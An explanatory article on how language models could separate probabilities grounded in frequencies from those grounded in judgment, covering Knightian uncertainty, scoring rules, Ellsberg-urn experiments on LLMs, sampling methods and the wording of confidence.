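# Teaching language models to separate frequency-based and singular-event uncertainty

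## Repeatable events, singular events and what a probability says about each

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, often written as a percentage, that expresses how likely something is. When users ask for probabilities, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give them in the same format whether they are based on counts of many similar events or on judgment about a situation with no close parallel.

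Suppose a user asks a language model for three probabilities: that a fair coin lands heads, that it rains in the user's city tomorrow, and that two states which have never fought each other go to war within ten years. The model answers 50%, 30% and 5%, but the percentages alone don't show the user what each is based on. The coin figure follows from the coin's symmetry and agrees with a long record of tosses. Forecasters get the rain figure from weather models, whose past forecasts they can check against actual rainfall. There is no such record for the war, and one careful expert might defend 1% while another defends 15%.

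### Knight's three types and Keynes's examples

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probability judgments by how well a person can group a case with similar ones. "A priori" probability comes from symmetry. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. "Statistical" probability comes from records of past cases, such as the share of buildings in a region that burn down in a year. Nobody can deduce that share from first principles, but an insurer who covers enough buildings can treat the losses as a fixed cost. Champagne makers do the same with bottles that burst in the cellar.

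Knight's remaining type is the "estimate", for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some arithmetic and then makes a judgment, but there are too few comparable decisions to tabulate how often such judgments are wrong. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity.

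John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line with examples that fit the user's three questions. Roulette is not uncertain in Keynes's sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as is the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. Keynes saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability on such matters and wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation. On Keynes's view, a model that gives the war a 5% probability is giving the user a figure that people can only pretend to have calculated.

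Knight drew a less absolute distinction than the label "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He held that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree, because no insurer has perfectly uniform cases and there is probably always some basis for comparison. One could ask what share of factory extensions succeed, though Knight doubted that any manufacturer would act on the answer. He thought the same person's earlier judgments were a more useful class. Someone who has been right in eight of ten past business decisions has a rough frequency to attach to the next one, even if the decisions had little else in common. This matters for language models because a developer can collect thousands of a model's forecasts far more easily than Knight's manufacturer could collect business decisions.

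Knight also insisted that people make two separate judgments, one about what will happen and one about how far to trust that opinion, and that their actions depend on both. In current terms these are first-order uncertainty, about the outcome, and second-order uncertainty, about which probability to assign to it. The economist Irving Fisher had held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. A model that gives only a 5% probability for the war has given a complete answer if Fisher was right, but if Knight was right it has left out how far to trust that figure.

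### Frequencies and betting prices

Whether the war has a probability depends on what a probability is, and statisticians and philosophers have disagreed about that for roughly a century. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the simplest frequency view, in which an outcome's probability is its base rate, the share of cases in a reference class (a chosen set of comparable cases) in which it occurs. This definition works well for insurance but poorly for single events. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it also arises for wars and presidential elections.

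The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability over an infinite sequence of observations, which he called a "kollektiv". One of his examples follows a large group of healthy forty-year-old men and records a one for each who survives the year and a zero for each who dies. The frequency of zeros is a fact about the whole sequence. As Yap explains in an article on teaching probability, von Mises concluded that a probability of death belongs to the population and not to any individual in it, such as "Mr. X". By that standard, the model's 5% for the war is meaningless rather than inaccurate. The 50% for the coin likewise describes a long run of tosses and is not a probability for the next toss.

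Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage took the opposite view, that a probability measures one person's degree of belief. De Finetti defined it through a bet. Someone's probability for an event is the price at which that person would willingly either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives the war 5% would trade a one-dollar ticket on it at five cents. The procedure works in the same way for coins and for rain, and it needs no second case. Ramsey and Savage went further and derived probabilities from preferences. If a person is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X happens and C if it does not, then, writing u for how much the person values each result,

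P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

With B worth 100, C worth 0 and A worth 5, the person's probability for X is 5%.

A forecaster whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a forecaster prices a war ticket at 5 cents and a no-war ticket at 85. An opponent can buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument only rules out prices that are inconsistent with one another. A forecaster who gives war a 95% chance and peace 5% is as safe from a Dutch book as one who gives the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the betting definition of probability assumes a single fair price. Someone who would buy the war ticket at 2 cents but sell it only at 12 has no such price, and a probability range describes that person's opinion better than one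 number.

De Finetti summed up his position in the sentence "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that de Finetti meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world. The statistician David Spiegelhalter defends a similar view in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). He observes that a meteorologist can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" that could check a 70% chance of rain. He makes an exception for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, dice and a few natural processes such as genetic inheritance, where it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability. He also grants that some assumptions are better justified than others. So even people who regard every probability as a judgment can accept a version of Knight's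 distinction.

When a model can give only one number, the betting view leaves out how much new evidence would change the forecast. A 50% forecast for a coin toss and a 50% forecast for a war justify the same price for a single bet today. But a few more tosses of a carefully examined coin should hardly change its 50%, while one reliable report of troops at a border could change the war forecast a lot.

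### One person in several reference classes

Counting past cases requires deciding which cases to count. For example, a forty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to several classes with different death rates. In invented figures, 2 in 1,000 men of his age die within a year, compared with 4 in 1,000 smokers of that age and 1 in 1,000 marathon runners. All three rates are correct and he belongs to all three classes, but the highest rate is four times the lowest. This is called the reference class problem. One remedy is to narrow the class to forty-year-old smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a stable rate, and further narrowing eventually leaves only the man himself.

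Knight noticed a paradox. If insurers could form groups of men exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances, and if nature is uniform, then in any given period either every man in a group would die or none would. The intermediate frequencies that insurers use exist only because their groups are mixed.

Building on this observation, Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability comes from a prediction method with two parts, a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have used other categories. Höltgen argues that calling a roulette wheel fair is also a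 choice of description. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a better description, with a device that improved on the standard odds in real casinos.

Some probabilities are better founded than others because they depend less on the choice of reference class. For an ordinary coin flip, nearly every plausible class gives about 50%. For the smoker, the plausible classes give between 0.1% and 0.4%. For the war, a forecaster could count all pairs of states, only neighbours with a disputed border, or only pairs with nuclear weapons, and the base rates might differ much more. Psychologists call starting from such a class taking the outside view. A model could report how much the probability varies across reasonable classes, as a rough measure of how well founded it is.

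### Checking probabilities against outcomes

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 30% was right, so evaluators look at many forecasts together. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies of the events. For example, about 60 of 100 events that a forecaster puts at 0.6 should happen. Höltgen uses a broader definition, under which a set of forecasts is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Forecasts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1, so they meet this definition if exactly one of the three events happens.

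The events in such a set need not resemble one another. Under Spiegelhalter's favourite definition of probability, given in the Scientific American essay, a 70% forecast means that the event should happen on 70% of all the occasions when the same forecaster gives 70%. The idea is close to Knight's class of one person's earlier judgments, and evaluators can use it to score forecasts of elections and wars as well as rain.

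A worked example by Stephan Kolassa has 64 forecasts at five levels:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The forecaster is well calibrated at 75% and nearly so at 50%. The serious errors are at the ends of the scale, where a quarter of the events judged "impossible" happened.

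Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the usual measure of overall accuracy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Kolassa's 64 forecasts average 0.199. Giving every event the overall rate of 30 in 64 would have scored 0.249, so the forecaster did better by distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones, but lost a little of that gain to poor calibration.

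The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. If the penalty were the plain difference instead, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so training a model on that rule would reward exaggeration.

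None of these measures depends on why a forecaster chose a number. A 50% forecast about a coin or a war scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Pooling forecasts can also hide poor calibration on one type of event. Suppose 90 of 100 forecasts of 50% concern coin flips and the other 10 concern wars. If 45 of the coins land heads and one of the wars breaks out, then 46 of the 100 events happened, which looks like decent calibration even though the war forecasts were far too high.

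### Whether an event repeats, and how well founded its probability is

Discussions of this subject often confuse whether an event happens once or many times with whether anyone has good grounds for its probability. The next flip of a coin will happen only once, just as a particular war does, but the flip has a huge number of close precedents. An unprecedented event here means a singular event with no close set of past cases.

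The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be used to sort events into repeatable and singular ones. People attribute aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the world and epistemic uncertainty to missing knowledge. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ülkümen (2011) reviewed psychological research on the difference and found that people tend to think of epistemic uncertainty in terms of a single case that is either true or false, and of aleatoric uncertainty in terms of a class of possible outcomes with relative frequencies. People may therefore often think of repeatable events as aleatoric and singular events as epistemic.

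| Event | Close past cases to count? | Any randomness left? |
|---|---|---|
| Next flip of a fair coin | Very many | Yes |
| Fair coin that has landed under someone's hand | Very many | No |
| First toss of a visibly bent coin | None yet | Yes |
| Trivia question | The model's own answers to similar questions | No |
| War between two states that have never fought | Few, and only loosely similar | Probably, along with facts that some people already know |

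Uncertainty can be epistemic and still be supported by a frequency. Spiegelhalter flips a coin in front of an audience, looks at it and covers it. The audience's uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic, because nothing random remains, but 50% is still the right probability for heads and the same long record of tosses still supports it. People do react to the change, however. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six placed trays under coloured doors to catch a block from a bag. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each of the two doors. When the block had been drawn but was still hidden, most put a tray under only one, though they knew no more about its colour than before.

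A toss of a bent coin is a repeatable event, but if nobody has tossed the coin yet, its probability of heads is a guess. Each toss reduces the epistemic uncertainty about how far the bend favours one side, while the uncertainty about the outcome of any particular toss remains.

Trivia questions have fixed answers, but for de Finetti a fixed answer could still be uncertain. The preface reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* uses the digits of π as an example. A person who has not computed them can be as uncertain about them as about a table of random numbers. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that the 10,000th digit of e either is or is not a 5, so its probability of being 5 is not 0.1. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replies on the blog by asking why the laws of mathematics should fix the probability of the digit when the laws of physics do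 not fix that of a coin toss. The reply seems right, at least for anyone who has to act before doing the calculation. A model's 80% confidence in a trivia answer can also correspond to a frequency, if the model has answered many similar questions and been right on 80% of them.

Wars and military operations involve both sorts of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen use the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. Barack Obama called it "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there, which was already settled but unknown to American intelligence. Whether the raid would succeed also depended on chance, such as how the equipment performed that night. Both uncertainties concerned the same singular event, so its singularity did not determine which sort was present. A war between two states that have never fought is similar. One government may already have decided to attack, and accidents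 may still determine whether it does.

A model would therefore mislabel the covered coin and the bent coin if it sorted its answers either by whether the event repeats or by whether the outcome is random. A reader benefits from knowing how much evidence supports the probability and whether that evidence consists of counts or judgment.

Developers of language models need to decide whether a model should word a probability based on counts differently from an equal probability based on judgment. If it should, they also need to know whether training can produce that difference and whether anyone can check that the wording matches the evidence. Checking is the harder part, because an outcome shows only whether the event happened, and proper scoring rules give equal probabilities the same score for the same outcome.

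## Known and unknown odds: urns and coin flips

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each colour. Someone with no reason to expect one colour more than the other would give red a 50% probability in both urns, although the evidence for that probability is very different. Most people would still rather bet on the known urn. Researchers have since offered the same bets to language models.

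### Why no single probability fits the usual choice

Suppose a player wins $100 for drawing a named colour. Most people don't mind whether they bet on red or black, but in both cases they prefer to draw from the known urn. As *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007) explains, this conflicts with expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let p be the player's probability of red in the unknown urn. If the player prefers the known urn when betting on red, p must be below 0.5. If they also prefer it when betting on black, 1 − p must be below 0.5, so p would have to be above 0.5 as well, which is impossible. The player acts as if red and black each had a probability of, for example, 45%, although the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

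A player who finds the two urns equally good could also pick the known one twice out of habit, which would not break any rule. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes an experiment that rules out this explanation. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn holds 100 balls that are green or yellow. Subjects bet on white, green or yellow, and win $10 if that colour comes up. White has a 49% chance of winning, but anyone who assigns a single probability to each colour must give green or yellow at least 50%, so white is never their best bet.

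In the standard version, about 60% of subjects bet on the known urn for both colours, according to *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017). It cites a review by Oechssler and Roomets of 39 experimental studies, in which the median share was 59%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

### Judging each bet by its worst case

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model that explains the usual choice. The agent represents its belief as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. It calculates a bet's expected value under each distribution and judges the bet by the lowest result. Economists call this maxmin expected utility because the agent picks the option with the highest minimum.

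Suppose a player thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%. A $100 bet on red is then worth $30 in the worst case, when 30% of the balls are red. A $100 bet on black is also worth $30 in the worst case, when 70% are red. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth $50, so the player prefers the known urn both times. The contradiction disappears because the player uses a different probability of red for each bet.

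The value of a ticket now depends on what else the player owns. Someone who holds both a red and a black ticket on the unknown urn is certain to win $100, and the model values the pair at $100 but each ticket alone at $30.

Judging only by the worst case is extreme, and a milder rule also gives some weight to the best case. If the player puts a weight of 55% on the worst case and 45% on the best, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.55 × 30 + 0.45 × 70 = $48. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to the choices of 154 people in an earlier experiment. The subjects divided money among three assets, only one of which would pay out. One asset had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, which means mild ambiguity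 aversion. This rule was the better fit for 42.9% of the subjects, while a fixed probability of one third for each asset was the better fit for 44.8%. Ambiguity aversion is therefore common among people but far from universal.

### Whether the preference is a mistake

Bayesians hold that an agent should have one probability for each event and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. On their view the usual choice is an error, and another of Ellsberg's examples shows why. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV:

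| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People tend to prefer I to II and IV to III. But a yellow ball pays the same under I as under II, and the same under III as under IV. If the player ignores the yellow column, the two comparisons are identical. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle requires the player to ignore it, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

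The pattern can also cost money. Bets II and III, placed on the same draw, together pay $100 whatever the colour, and so do bets I and IV. Someone who starts with II and III and pays a dollar for each preferred swap ends up with the same guaranteed $100 but has spent two dollars.

Defenders of the worst-case model can answer that the player loses only by evaluating each swap in isolation. A player who applies the model to all the bets they hold refuses to swap II for I, because I and III together are worth only about $67 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. *On rereading Savage* (2021) also reaches a verdict that depends on the set-up. It calls ambiguity aversion clearly irrational in one set-up, but says it is not obvious that a person who makes single bets on independent draws violates the sure-thing principle.

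Another Bayesian argument uses a coin. The player faces the original unknown urn and flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If r of the 100 balls are red, the chance of winning is

½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100 = ½.

The coin flip therefore gives the player a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A worst-case player can agree and value this plan at $50. But once the flip has come out for red, the player holds an ordinary bet on red and values it at $30. This drop is hard to justify, because the player has learned nothing about the urn.

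However, people have good practical reasons to be cautious about unknown odds. Chen observes in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that in typical Ellsberg experiments, somebody else knows what the unknown urn contains. People may have learned to avoid bets against better-informed opponents, which is sensible when buying a used car. This explains a reluctance to bet on red, or on black, if the experimenter chooses the colour. It does not fully explain why people avoid both colours, since one urn cannot be short of red and black at the same time.

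Both sides agree that the player knows more about one urn than the other, but they disagree about whether that should change the value of a single bet. A language model could therefore tell a user that one 50% estimate is better supported than another without treating the bet with known odds as better.

### What language models choose

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on Ellsberg's urn problem. Their prompt described both urns and offered $20 for drawing a red ball from the urn the model chose, then made the same offer for black. In all 400 responses, 100 per model, the models chose the urn with known odds for both colours, as people commonly do. The models did much better on questions about beliefs. For example, when asked for the probability of tails after an unbiased coin had landed heads, they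 avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is now due, in every response.

The uniformity is striking because only about 60% of people choose this way, but the prompt allows other explanations. It offers exactly equal odds, has no option for indifference and lists the known urn first both times. A model that considered the urns equal and always took the first option would give the same answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models on risky choices, found that the order of the options affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

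In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families and randomized the order of the options. In one version of their prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and a red ball won $30. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent between the urns.

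Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the preference for known odds. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 followed expected value closely when the prompt stated the odds, but it still showed strong ambiguity aversion when the odds were missing. Tak and colleagues weakened the preference in some models by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the models' internal activations, although this gave the models no new information about the urns.

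Their prompt has a different weakness because it covered only red. A model that assigned a single 40% probability to red in the unknown urn would also choose the known one, and given that belief, it would be right. Detecting an inconsistency would require its choice for black too. Together, the two experiments make it likely that these models generally prefer known odds, but each leaves open an explanation that the other rules out. Bini's models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026.

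### What a bet reveals about a model's uncertainty

Choosing the known urn doesn't show that a model represents the two urns differently in any deeper sense. Ellsberg's paradox appears in textbooks, lecture notes and popular articles, usually along with the answer most people give, so a model trained on such text could reproduce that answer from memory. Bini and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that models' preferences become more human-like partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them towards answers that people like.

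Changing a problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong can help show whether a model is copying that answer or applying a general rule. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payout for which people will pay only a limited sum. It changes the game's structure to test whether a model evaluates risk coherently or only gives finite, human-looking bids. In a similar test with urns, the known urn could have 40 red balls out of 100, and the unknown urn between 50 and 90. Even a player who judges by the worst case should then bet on red from the unknown urn. A model that still chose the known urn would be following the textbook answer and ignoring the numbers.

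A model's choices are also poor evidence of its beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good. So a model can state a reasonable probability but make a choice that implies a different one.

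Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, reached a related conclusion by fitting a statistical model of choice with separate terms for an agent's beliefs, its values and how consistently it acts on them. In simulations with realistic amounts of data, the model estimated consistency fairly well from the agent's choices, but beliefs and values were hard to tell apart. Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Ellsberg-style urns, but ruled out using it to test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event.

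Developers who want to know what a model believes about the urns should therefore ask for its probabilities as well as its bets.

### Recognizing a coin's odds and flipping the coin

Even when a prompt states the odds, a language model may be able to recognize outcomes that fit them without being able to generate such outcomes itself. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) showed this with Llama 3.1 70B in *Flipping Against All Odds*. They used a program to simulate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose probability of giving a 1 rather than a 0 ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They asked the model whether each set of flips could have come from each coin. It was good at rejecting the wrong coins and made only minor errors on the right ones.

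Next they had the model produce the flips itself, one answer per query, and judged the results the same way. This time the flips often failed to match the coin they were supposed to come from, except when the probability was 0 or 1. The model produced too many 1s. The original prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, and giving both probabilities reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking for longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help the other models.

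Xiao and colleagues measured the error by requesting coin flips at 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, comparing each probability with the observed frequency of 1s, and adding up the gaps. Llama's total averaged 19.81 across four wordings, or about 20 percentage points per coin. A perfect sampler would score roughly 3, since 100 flips seldom match the true probability exactly.

Evaluators sometimes measure a model's uncertainty by the probabilities it assigns to the next token, the next piece of text it might write. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models for long lists of the numbers 1 to 4, with 2 appearing 70% of the time. Models such as Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly certain of the next number at almost every step, yet the overall frequencies roughly matched the request. Others, including GPT-4o and Mistral Small, spread their probability more at each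 step. A token probability close to 100% can therefore come from a model that is carrying out a plan for the whole list, so evaluators can infer little from it about whether the model understood the 70%.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues reduced the bias by adapting rejection sampling, a standard statistical method that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. Their version, verbalized rejection sampling, puts the method into an ordinary prompt:

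1. A computer program flips a fair coin and records a 1 or a 0.
2. The prompt gives the model the target probability, the fair coin's probability and the recorded number.
3. The model explains its reasoning and answers T to accept the number or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps accepted numbers, discards rejected ones and repeats the process until it has enough.

Suppose the target is a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.3. The fair coin produces too many 1s, so the model should accept every 0 but only some of the 1s. The method first finds how far the fair coin falls short of the target for either number:

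M = max(0.3/0.5, 0.7/0.5) = 1.4.

The model should then accept a 1 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%, and a 0 with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5), or 100%. Out of 100 fair flips, it keeps about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so about 30% of the flips it keeps are ones.

With this procedure, Llama's total error fell from 19.81 to 6.08. The error also fell for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, in most cases by more than half. The procedure helps even though accepting a number 43% of the time is itself a biased coin flip, which the model does badly, because the model has to act randomly only when the fair coin shows a 1. If 100 flips give 50 zeros and 50 ones, and the model accepts 53% of the ones instead of 43%, it keeps about 26 ones alongside the 50 zeros. The result is 35% ones instead of 30%, so a ten-point error in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about five points in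 the share of ones.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the prompt alone could explain the gain. In one variant, they always proposed a 1 and treated the model's decision to accept or reject it as the coin flip, with no outside randomness. The model often left M out of its calculation, so they also tried telling it to include M.

| Procedure (Llama 3.1 70B) | Total error |
|---|---|
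| Direct flips | 19.81 |
| Rejection prompt, always proposing a 1 | 11.86 |
| The same, with an instruction to include M | 18.45 |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | 6.08 |
| The same, with an instruction to include M | 7.36 |

The prompt alone produced more than half of the improvement, but most of that gain disappeared when the model did the arithmetic correctly. The full procedure kept nearly all of its advantage, which suggests that the algorithm matters more than the wording. However, part of the procedure's success comes from the program that supplies the fair flips. Someone who only needs random numbers can have the model run a random number generator.

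### Fifty percent sure of heads, or sure of a fifty percent chance

A model can correctly give heads a 50% probability when the coin is known to be fair, when nothing is known about its bias and every bias is treated as equally likely, or when the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. In the last case, 50% is the correct probability even though the coin's own chance of heads must be either 0% or 100%.

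Bayes' rule distinguishes these states. After each toss, it gives more weight to the biases that made the result more likely. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

| What the model knows about the coin | Heads on the first toss | First two tosses match | Heads after three heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
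| It is fair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every bias is equally likely | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| It has two heads or two tails | 50% | 100% | 100% |

There is some evidence that language models can make such updates. Gupta and others (2025), cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that models given enough example tosses revise their estimate of a coin's bias roughly as Bayes' rule requires. If a coin is known to be fair, however, a run of heads should not change the estimate at all. Bini and colleagues tested a simple case of this with a coin question, and all four of their main models passed.

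The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described the same difference for Ellsberg's urns in 1985. They wrote that with the known urn "one is at least certain about the uncertainty" (quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). They also warned that examples with urns and coins can be misleading, because people seldom know exactly how real events come about.

A Bayesian who assigns one probability to each event can treat the known and unknown urns differently without being averse to ambiguity. For a single draw, the Bayesian gives red a 50% probability in both urns. For two draws, with the first ball returned before the second draw, the probability that the colours match is 50% for the known urn and about 67% for the unknown one, if every mixture is equally likely. A developer could put both questions to a language model. If it answered 50% to both for the unknown urn, it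 would be treating that urn as if it were known to be half red.

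## How people, climate scientists and AI developers word uncertainty

English speakers can put a number on an uncertain claim by saying "I'm 75% sure" or "I think there's a 75% chance". In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) call phrases with "sure", "confident" or "certain" confidence statements, and phrases with "chance", "likely" or "probability" likelihood statements. They expected people to use confidence statements mostly for epistemic uncertainty, which concerns knowable facts, and likelihood statements mostly for aleatoric uncertainty, which concerns random events. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural, as does "there's a 75% chance that a fair coin lands heads at least once in two flips". Both sound slightly odd with the phrases swapped. If people follow this convention closely enough, a language model could use it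 to show what kind of evidence a probability is based on.

### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

Ülkümen and colleagues first looked at the New York Times of 2008 and 2009, where they found 965 statements in which a person expressed uncertainty about a real event. Of these, 361 used confidence words and 604 used likelihood words. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis then classified each statement by its basis, its subject and the speaker's control over the event.

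| Type of statement | Share with likelihood words |
|---|---|
| Speaker relies on calculation or logic | 94% |
| Speaker relies on trends or facts | 79% |
| Speaker relies on intuition or gives no basis | 51% |
| Event lies in the future | 71% |
| Event lies in the past | 45% |
| Speaker has no control over the event | 69% |
| Speaker has some influence over the event | 21% |

People who relied on data clearly preferred likelihood words such as "chance" and "likely", but these words were not a reliable sign of data. Of the 604 likelihood statements, 315 (52%) relied on calculation, trends or facts, and the other 289 relied on intuition or gave no basis. The coders read the statements, so the wording may have influenced how they classified them.

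In the next study, 154 students at the University of Southern California considered ten events each, such as going to a party at the weekend or a major earthquake hitting Los Angeles within ten years. They chose whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance" sounded more natural and then filled in the number. They also rated how knowable and how random each event was on seven-point scales. Both ratings had small effects. Each extra point of knowability raised the share of "sure" answers by about 3 percentage points, and each extra point of randomness lowered it by about 2. The choice also depended on the probability itself. Few people would say "I am 5% sure that war will break out", whatever their evidence. The average number filled in was 74.7% for "sure" and 53.2% for "chance", and students chose "chance" for 68% of the events to which they gave 50% or less.

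In a follow-up with 40 students, those who believed more strongly that they control what happens to them chose "sure" more often for events in their own lives, but not reliably more often for events in the wider world.

To find out what listeners infer, Ülkümen and colleagues showed 128 students ten pairs of speakers who gave the same probability for the same event, one using the word "sure" and the other "chance". The students decided which speaker was more likely to have had a particular reason in mind. The main analysis covered the 105 students who, when a question offered two reasons, always assigned them to different speakers. These students gave the predicted answer to an average of 7.78 of the ten questions, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

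Results were less even on individual questions. On the four that offered only one reason, students linked "sure" to personal knowledge more consistently than they linked "chance" to frequencies. When the reason was that a man had a specific person in mind to marry, 88% of the students assigned it to the man who was "80% sure" he would marry within three years. When the reason was an attempt to recall a newspaper's report of a game, 85% assigned it to the speaker who was "80% sure" who had won. Only 66% thought the woman who gave a "60% chance" of going to the beach was the one thinking about how often she goes, and only 61% assigned "Brian parks in lot C on most days" to the speaker who used "chance".

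Two more experiments tested whether the words affect how people think. In one, 374 people completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that…" and "I think there is a 60% chance that…". Openings that expressed confidence, like the first, led them to write about events they later rated as more knowable and less random. Two judges who saw the events without the openings agreed. However, the wording and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 3% of the variation in the participants' ratings and 5% in the judges'.

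In the other experiment, 299 students at the University of California, Los Angeles judged whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. Each read that Tom wears a cap either a few times a week or almost every day, and that they had either a vague sense or a firmer impression of having seen him in it. Students who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The two groups' average answers did not differ reliably. The experiment tested only people, but if models react the same way, a user who asks "how sure are you?" could get an answer that neglects the base rate.

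### "I am" and "there is"

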